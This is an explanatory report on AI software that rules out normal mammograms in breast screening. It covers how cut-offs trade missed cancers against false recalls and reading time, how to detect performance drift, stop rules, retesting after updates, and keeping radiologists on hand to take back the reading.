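| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 141 | 5,803 | 41 |

A programme needs to know how many false recalls to accept per additional cancer found before it can judge whether avoiding 81 false recalls is worth missing one cancer. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) infer this number from radiologists' behaviour. Radiologists can always find a few more cancers by recalling more women. If experienced radiologists strike the right balance, they stop at the point where one more cancer is no longer worth the extra false recalls. An earlier US analysis put that point at 162 false recalls per additional cancer, and Fan and colleagues estimate 111 for European double reading.

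These figures are much higher than the average, which in San Francisco was about 13 false recalls for every cancer radiologists found. The last few cancers are the hardest to find, so each one found comes with far more false recalls.

If one lost cancer counts as much as 162 false recalls, the 2,444 false recalls avoided at a cut-off of 0.05 offset about 15 lost cancers, but the programme would lose 30. Radiologists would have to find about 12% of the cancers they used to miss to reduce the loss to 15. At 0.20, the 5,803 false recalls avoided offset about 36 lost cancers, but the programme would lose 75 even if radiologists found every cancer in the examinations they still read. If their reading doesn't improve, only the 0.02 cut-off gives a net benefit, and that result is based on only two lost cancers.

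Fan and colleagues applied the same method to an earlier US simulation and one from Norway. None of the cut-offs gave a significant improvement over having radiologists read every examination. But in the US data, the loss was small and not statistically significant until the software removed more than 30% of examinations.

Bernstein and colleagues object that such exchange rates are hard to define and to justify, economically or ethically. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that different statistical models give different values, and that a single figure ignores differences between groups of women. The method also assumes that radiologists already strike the right balance. US radiologists may recall some women partly because they fear being sued, which would raise the figure without reflecting what women want.

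Still, any cut-off a programme chooses implies an exchange rate, even if the programme doesn't state one. If it chooses 0.20 and reading doesn't improve, it accepts 141 more missed cancers in return for 5,803 fewer false recalls and the time saved. It is better to discuss that exchange openly before choosing.

### Put a value on reading time

The exchange rate includes the benefit of fewer false recalls but not the radiologists' time saved. At a cut-off of 0.05, the programme saves 1,371 readings for each cancer it no longer recalls. Raising the cut-off to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings but loses another 111 cancers, or one for every 397 readings saved, which is over three times the rate at 0.05.

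The value of those readings depends on how the programme uses them. In San Francisco, radiologists found one cancer in every 160 examinations. If they used the 1,371 readings for women who would otherwise go unscreened, they might find eight or nine cancers for the one they missed. This estimate is optimistic, because clearly normal mammograms are quicker to read than average and screening more women takes machines and staff. But as with the Córdoba figures, a higher cut-off is easier to justify where readers are scarce.

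### Other ways to choose a cut-off

The 0.20 cut-off comes from Youden's J, a common statistical rule that picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Bernstein and colleagues call the result "mathematically optimal", but that holds only if one percentage point of sensitivity is worth one percentage point of specificity. In their data, one percentage point of sensitivity is about nine cancers, and one of specificity is about 1,134 normal mammograms. The rule therefore leaves a cancer unread if catching it would mean reading more than about 131 normal mammograms. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds each, reading 131 takes about 85 minutes, and few screening programmes would knowingly leave a cancer unread to save that much time.

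Another method is to set the cut-off just low enough to retain every known cancer. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports that this would have left 43.8% of examinations unread and avoided 31.7% of unnecessary recalls, with no cancers missed in the test data. If the next group of women has as many cancers as the test data and is otherwise similar, there is an even chance that at least one of its cancers will score below the cut-off. In the larger San Francisco dataset, even a cut-off that left only 10% of examinations unread missed three cancers.

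The same thing happened in a study of tissue samples, *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026). The researchers chose a cut-off at which every cleared case in their earlier data was free of cancer. When they applied it to new cases, 95.3% of those it cleared were free of cancer, so about one in 21 had cancer. Cancer is far more common in such samples than in screening, so the rate doesn't carry over to mammograms, but setting a cut-off this way has the same weakness there.

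The cut-off should be tested on examinations that weren't used to set it, as in *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022). Results also vary between products, so a hospital can't copy a cut-off from one to another, even if both give scores on the same scale. Lab Manager describes a simulation in which AI left 34.9% of mammograms unread and avoided 262 recalls per 10,000 women without missing any of the 55 cancers that radiologists had found. Mirai, another AI model, left nearly the same share unread but missed between two and three cancers per 10,000.

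### Who sets the acceptable loss

The manufacturer often strongly influences the cut-off. Vara's monitoring system sets the operating point at each site, according to The Next Web. Other products give the hospital more control. *FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit* (Hall, 2026) describes selectable thresholds that let users trade sensitivity against specificity, although US mammography rules still require a physician to interpret every examination.

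Manufacturers and hospitals have reasons to prefer a high cut-off. A product that saves more work is easier to sell, and a department short of radiologists needs the time saved. Women with cancers on the unread examinations bear most of the harm. Bernstein and colleagues want several groups to share the decision and to consider patients' preferences along with staffing, the law and each institution's tolerance for risk.

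Many women are wary of this use of AI. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between hypothetical screening programmes. About 40% cared most about accuracy, 42% were averse to AI replacing human readers, and 18% had strong concerns about matters such as foreign ownership of the software. On average, they would accept AI triage, in which specialists don't examine very low-risk mammograms, only if results came 21 days sooner. That is impossible because the current wait is 14 days.

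Participants made hypothetical choices, and only 21% knew that two radiologists currently read each mammogram, so real behaviour might differ. But even a small fall in attendance would matter. Pearce and colleagues predicted that uptake would fall by 5.3% if AI replaced one of the two readers, compared with giving both readers the AI's results. If 5.3% of the San Francisco examinations had never taken place, radiologists would have found about 38 fewer cancers, which is more than the 30 missed at a cut-off of 0.05.

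People also seem to hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), staff in a Danish radiology department said they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of cancers missed by radiologists than of those missed by AI. A screening programme that promises only to miss no more cancers than before may therefore not satisfy the women it invites. But if it insists on software that never misses a cancer, it may give up an arrangement that finds more cancers overall.

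A single department has too little data to set the maximum loss. If it screens 10,000 women a year and its results match those in San Francisco, only about four cancers a year will fall at or below a cut-off of 0.05. A national or regional screening authority could set the maximum loss for all its sites and include women who attend screening in the decision. It should do so before anyone sees how much work each cut-off would save. Each department could then choose a lower cut-off than the authority allows, but not a higher one.

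Suppose an authority accepts the loss of at most one cancer per 10,000 women screened, and gives no credit for better reading of the retained examinations. In the San Francisco data, a cut-off of 0.03 loses 11 recalled cancers, or just under one per 10,000. But with so few cancers, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 1.6 per 10,000. A cut-off of 0.02 meets the rule, with an upper limit of about 0.55 per 10,000, but saves only 10% of the readings. The authority could use 0.02 for now and move to 0.03 if more data bring the upper limit for 0.03 below one per 10,000.

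## Monitor the product and decide when to restore human reading

A cut-off that misses one cancer per 10,000 women this year may miss more next year. Drift, a change in performance over time, can follow a new scanner, a change in patients or a software update. Radiologists who read every examination may catch some of the extra errors, but if the software clears examinations alone, the department has to detect drift from other signs and restore human reading.

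Many departments aren't set up to monitor AI products. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Their most common method was to compare the AI's results with old reports by hand, and their biggest difficulty was a lack of time and money. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents weren't comparing the AI's accuracy with radiologists' diagnoses.

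### What shows up at once and what arrives late

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes changes in the patients or images from changes in the AI's accuracy. A department can check for changes in the images every day, but it needs the true diagnoses to measure accuracy, and these are often late, expensive to collect or unavailable.

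| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, software version and type of scan | With each examination | An upgrade, a new machine or an unsuitable scan | Whether accuracy has changed |
| Missing results | Within minutes | An outage | Wrong results that arrive on time |
| Risk scores and alarm rate | Within days | A large shift in how the AI rates images | A few extra missed cancers |
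| Radiologists' overrides | The same day | A rise in false alarms | Errors that radiologists accept, or any error in an unread examination |
| Biopsy results | Days to weeks | Which recalled women have cancer | Cancers in women nobody recalled |
| Interval cancers | Months to years | Cancers that screening missed | A fault in time to protect the women already screened |

The alarm rate is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of missed cancers. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a month, five of whom have cancer, and the software flags 100 examinations. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, true alarms drop from an average of 4.5 a month to four. The total number of alarms then drops from 100 to 99.5, while chance alone commonly moves it by about ten in either direction.

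When a radiologist finds a cancer on a mammogram the AI did not flag, the department learns about the miss that day. Without a human reading, the miss looks the same in the records as thousands of correct normal results until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

### Why it takes 14 months to notice

The number of cancers needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is approximately

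*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* is about 69. At five cancers a month, collecting 69 takes 14 months, during which the software misses about 14 cancers instead of seven.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Months |
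|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 4 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 14 |
| 90% to 85% | About 250 | About 50 |

Even 14 months is optimistic for examinations that nobody reads, because the calculation assumes the programme knows about every cancer, including those the software missed. In a programme that screens every two years, some of these won't be found for another two years. The calculation also assumes a single test at the end. A programme that tests every month has more chances of a false alarm, so it needs a stricter limit, which lengthens the wait.

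Counting only the cancers the programme finds could avoid the wait for interval cancers, but a fall from 4.5 to 4 a month would take about nine years to confirm. This is because the number of women with cancer also varies from month to month, so the delay would remain even if radiologists found every cancer the software flagged.

The wait is much shorter for bleed triage, where signed reports show most of the misses. The hypothetical hospital, with 200 bleeds a year, would collect 69 in about four months.

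### How to notice sooner

**The programme should have radiologists re-read some of the cleared examinations.** If the software clears 600 of the 1,000 mammograms each month, those 600 contain one missed cancer every two months at 90% sensitivity, or one a month at 80%. If radiologists re-read all 600, the programme no longer has to wait for interval cancers, but it still needs about 14 months to collect 69 cancers and loses the time the AI was supposed to save.

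Re-reading a random tenth is manageable, at 60 readings a month, but even after the fall the sample would contain a missed cancer only once every ten months. Showing that misses had doubled would take nearly 10,000 re-readings, or more than 13 years at 60 a month. At PRAIM's average speed, that is over 100 hours of work. A small random sample is more useful for finding blurred or incomplete images, which are much more common than missed cancers.

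Re-reading examinations that score just below the cut-off finds more cancers per hour than re-reading a random sample. In the San Francisco data, at a cut-off of 0.20, the highest-scoring quarter of the unread examinations contained 66 of the 141 cancers that radiologists had recalled, so re-reading that quarter would find nearly twice as many of these cancers per reading as a random sample. However, re-reading only high-scoring examinations would miss a fault that gave obvious cancers very low scores, so the programme should also re-read some examinations at random.

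Sites can detect some faults sooner by pooling their results. Ten sites of this size together see 50 cancers a month, so they could collect 69 in about six weeks. This works if the same fault, such as a bad AI update, affects all of them. If sensitivity falls to 80% at only one site, perhaps because of a new scanner, the pooled figure falls from 90% to 89%, and detecting that change would take more than nine years. A registry therefore also has to examine each site separately. Sites have to share data and record which AI version and settings they use.

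**Checking the images before the AI analyses them** is the fastest method. Cardoso and colleagues recommend automatically checking the scanner settings and image quality, and withholding results from clinicians when a check fails. A programme could send those examinations to a radiologist. The main drawback is false alarms, since many upgrades do no harm.

The checks also take work to set up. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covered 498 UK mammography machines. They included seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software. The software version is stored with each image, but manufacturers record details of the image processing in different places, and the entries can be incomplete or wrong.

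**Compare the scores with a baseline.** Venugopal and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ:

divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of examinations in each score band before and after, and *m* is the average of the two. Suppose 70% of scores are usually low, 20% medium and 10% high, and after an upgrade the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The divergence is then 0.05. In an ordinary week of 230 examinations, chance alone would produce about 0.002, so the change would be detectable within a week, but the divergence would not show whether the AI or the patients had changed.

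In an example from Venugopal and colleagues, a scanner received a software update in week 6 and the divergence crossed its limit in week 7. In week 8 staff paused the AI for that scanner and fixed the image preparation. They retested the AI before turning it back on, and the divergence was normal again by week 10.

**Other AI models can help check the product's results.** In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used 2,919 head CTs to test a group of models that independently assess each scan and estimate how far to trust a commercial bleed detector's result. The method doesn't need confirmed diagnoses or access to the product's code, but all the models may miss the same faint bleed.

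### Cases of drift

How often drift occurs in radiology is unclear. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. According to the review, this figure should not be read as the share of medical products that will get worse.

The best-known case in breast screening followed a routine software upgrade to mammography machines. The AI's recall rate tripled, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. A new cut-off for the upgraded machines brought the rate back down. Mackenzie and colleagues note that the upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. The researchers had run the AI on old mammograms, so the higher recall rate didn't affect any women.

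In 2023, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's AI silently at 12 London sites run by two breast screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set the cut-off using data from around 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adjusted the cut-offs, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Kelly and colleagues consider drift hard to detect in screening because results varied so much from week to week.

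A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that a separate cut-off for each of three types of machine reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. A programme that replaces its machines may therefore need new cut-offs even if the AI and the patients stay the same.

Both upgrades and old cut-offs caused extra alarms in these cases, and extra alarms are hard to ignore. An upgrade that lowered the scores would cause fewer alarms. Radiologists would have less to read, and a busy department might welcome the change without asking whether the software was missing more cancers. The alarm rate should therefore have a minimum as well as a maximum.

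### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (2024) launched its Assess-AI registry in November 2024. A language model reads each anonymised radiology report and extracts whether the radiologist found, for example, a bleed. The registry compares that finding with the imaging AI's output, and staff can look up the disagreements locally, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). The registry covers about a dozen uses, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs.

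Comparing the product's results with radiologists' reports takes little work, but any test that treats those reports as the truth can mislead. If radiologists become less careful and accept more wrong results, agreement rises and the product appears to improve. The method also can't detect misses when software issues normal results by itself, because there is no radiologist's report to compare with.

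### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

Under the UK college's March 2026 guidance, departments should name one person responsible for monitoring and keep a list of products and software versions. They should monitor whether staff use the AI as intended, it processes all the relevant scans promptly, and its findings are accurate. Where possible, audits should use biopsy results or the patient's final outcome instead of the radiologist's report.

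The guidance leaves the limits to each department but gives an example. If disagreement between the AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review the affected cases and monitor more closely until it finds the cause. In audits of 100 cases, that would be a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 15 to 40 in audits of 500 almost certainly isn't. A review is still sensible with the smaller audits, because checking eight scans takes little time.

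### ATMON

Vara uses a system called ATMON to monitor its certified product, which reports normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says ATMON tracks changes in mammography machines, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If a signal goes outside its set limits, the system can automatically stop autonomous reporting at that site and return every examination to radiologists, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*.

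This design is sensible, but the description comes from Vara, whose announcement doesn't give the limits, how often a site has crossed them, or how many cancers the software could miss before ATMON reacted. Vara also says that regulators recognised its monitoring when they approved an earlier use of its AI. That suggests somebody outside the company examined the monitoring, but it doesn't give hospitals results they could check. The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues doesn't show that ATMON detects missed cancers in unread examinations either.

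At a single site doing 1,000 examinations a month, it takes about nine years to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity by monitoring the cancer detection rate, which is probably too slow. Vara says its platform handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If sensitivity fell equally at every site on the platform, the same calculation gives about two weeks. ATMON may therefore be good at catching an AI fault that affects every site, but a local fault would have to be detected from the machine data, scores or recall rate. Independent testers could introduce known faults into copies of old data, including faults that lower the scores, and measure how many cancers the software misses before ATMON stops it.

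### Decide in advance when to stop

The American College of Radiology's practice parameter asks sites to define stop rules. Sites should specify in these rules who acts and how quickly; otherwise, staff may spend weeks debating whether a signal is real. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends both warning and stop thresholds. The invented screening programme, with about 230 examinations and 23 alarms a week, might use these rules.

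| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New AI version, scanner or image processing without a retest | Radiologists read every examination from the affected machines | Radiographer or IT staff on duty |
| Fewer than 14 or more than 32 alarms in a week | Find the cause within two working days | Person responsible for monitoring |
| Fewer than 10 or more than 36 alarms in a week | Restore full human reading | Radiologist on duty |
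| Re-reading finds an obvious cancer in a cleared examination | Restore full human reading until an expert has reviewed the case | Radiologist on duty |
| Misses across the region pass the agreed limit | Restore full human reading at every site | Head of the regional programme |

The warning limits would produce two or three false warnings a year, and the stop limits about one false stop in seven years. If the limits were tighter, staff might learn to ignore the warnings. A slow rise or fall can stay within weekly limits, so the programme should also check the trend over several months.

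Anyone on duty who has the authority to stop the software should be able to do so without asking the vendor or a manager. Only the governance group should be able to restart it. Stopping the software unnecessarily adds some reading time, but wrongly leaving it running may lead to a patient's death. Stopping is riskier for bleed triage software, because patients with bleeds go back into the ordinary queue. A department should restore its time limit for reading every scan before or when it stops the software.

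The department doesn't always have to stop using the product completely. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a triage product isn't authorised for children, so it doesn't prioritise a child's brain bleed. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes the AI will flag it. The department then keeps using the product for adults and moves every child's head CT to the top of the list.

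### Review earlier patients and report the incident

Stopping the software protects only future patients, so the department also has to re-examine the results issued since the product last worked properly. If a fault began with an upgrade six weeks ago, about 830 of the invented programme's examinations have gone unread since then, and radiologists can read them in nine hours. If nobody knows when the fault began and the last reliable check was 14 months ago, radiologists have to read 8,400, which takes about 91 hours. At 80% sensitivity, these would contain about 14 cancers. A daily record of software versions can save a lot of this work by helping to show when a fault began.

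Radiologists should read all the affected examinations, not only those that a repaired version of the AI flags, because it may miss the same cancers. The repaired version can still help decide which examinations to read first. The programme should contact any woman whose result changes, explain what happened and arrange further tests quickly.

In the UK, the Royal College tells departments to report adverse incidents through the hospital's own system and the medical device regulator's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. These include events that almost caused an injury or that affected a diagnosis. A department should save the logs, images and software version before anyone repairs the product, because the manufacturer will need them to find the cause. Hospitals in the European Union must also monitor the system and report risks, but *The AI Act and the MDR post-market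 requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in the guidance on updates and human oversight.

### Retest after an update

A new version can be better on average but worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642. But 11 of the 737 had the highest score with the older version and a lower score with the newer one, as did 24 of the 200 interval cancers.

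The effect on rule-out depends on the cut-off. If nobody read examinations that scored 1 to 7, as in the Córdoba trial's AI strategy, the newer version would put ten of the cancers found at screening in the unread group, compared with 32 for the older version, and 67 interval cancers, compared with 61. This is a clear improvement overall, but a programme would have to run both versions to know that.

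A software update can also change measurements. After an update to software that measures lung nodules, an internal audit found that the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, according to the Royal College. In about 20% of patients, the two versions' size measurements differed enough to change follow-up.

*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests matching the retest to the size of the change. A new scanner model needs a full retest, while an upgrade to the same model may need only a check that the AI's results remain stable. The mammography case shows why even a small upgrade needs that check, because people could hardly see the difference in the images.

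When the AI changes, the department can run the old and new versions on the same stored examinations and have a radiologist review each examination whose score crosses the cut-off. When the scanner changes, old images won't show the effect, so radiologists should read all new images until the scores and alarm rate look normal. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some scanner upgrades can't be reversed, so it makes sense to upgrade one machine first.

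### When less oversight is justified

After a stop, the department should find the cause, fix it and retest the product before returning to the earlier level of oversight. Reducing oversight below that level requires more evidence. A year without warnings isn't enough, because the invented programme has only 60 cancer cases in that time, too few to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

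To show that fewer than one cleared examination in 1,000 contains cancer, the programme would need to re-read 3,000 cleared examinations and find no cancers, by the 3/*n* rule. At the Córdoba rate of one in 1,800, a sample of that size has only about a 19% chance of containing none, so a single site would usually need a larger sample that allows for a few cancers.

A cautious programme would make one change at a time, for example from two readers to one, and wait for interval cancer data from a complete screening round before considering another. It should also have results for the AI version it uses on its own types of machine, and have successfully rehearsed the return to human reading. If the AI or the machines change during the round, the earlier results may no longer apply.

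### Keep enough radiologists to take the work back

Sites need some human readers even when the AI works well. Kelly and colleagues note that a human second reader must stay available because the AI can't process every examination. If the AI fails at many sites at once, they need far more readers. Suppose 100 sites like the invented one use the same product, and a bad update forces them all to stop using it. Together, they have to find readers for 60,000 more examinations a month. At two readings per examination and one minute per reading, this takes 2,000 hours. If each radiologist can spend 80 hours a month on it, the sites need 25 extra radiologists.

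If the sites can find only ten readers, the backlog grows by 36,000 examinations a month. Using one reader per examination instead of two would cut that to 12,000 but might miss more cancers. The sites could also invite fewer women for a while, but this delays diagnosis for those who have to wait.

A programme can prepare to restore human reading by agreeing which radiologists would leave other work, which neighbouring programmes would help, and how many days each would need to start. The radiologists also need regular practice at reading without the AI. Every three months, the programme could switch to full human reading for a day without warning and measure how long the results take. If the radiologists can't keep up, the programme should lower the cut-off so that fewer examinations depend on the software.
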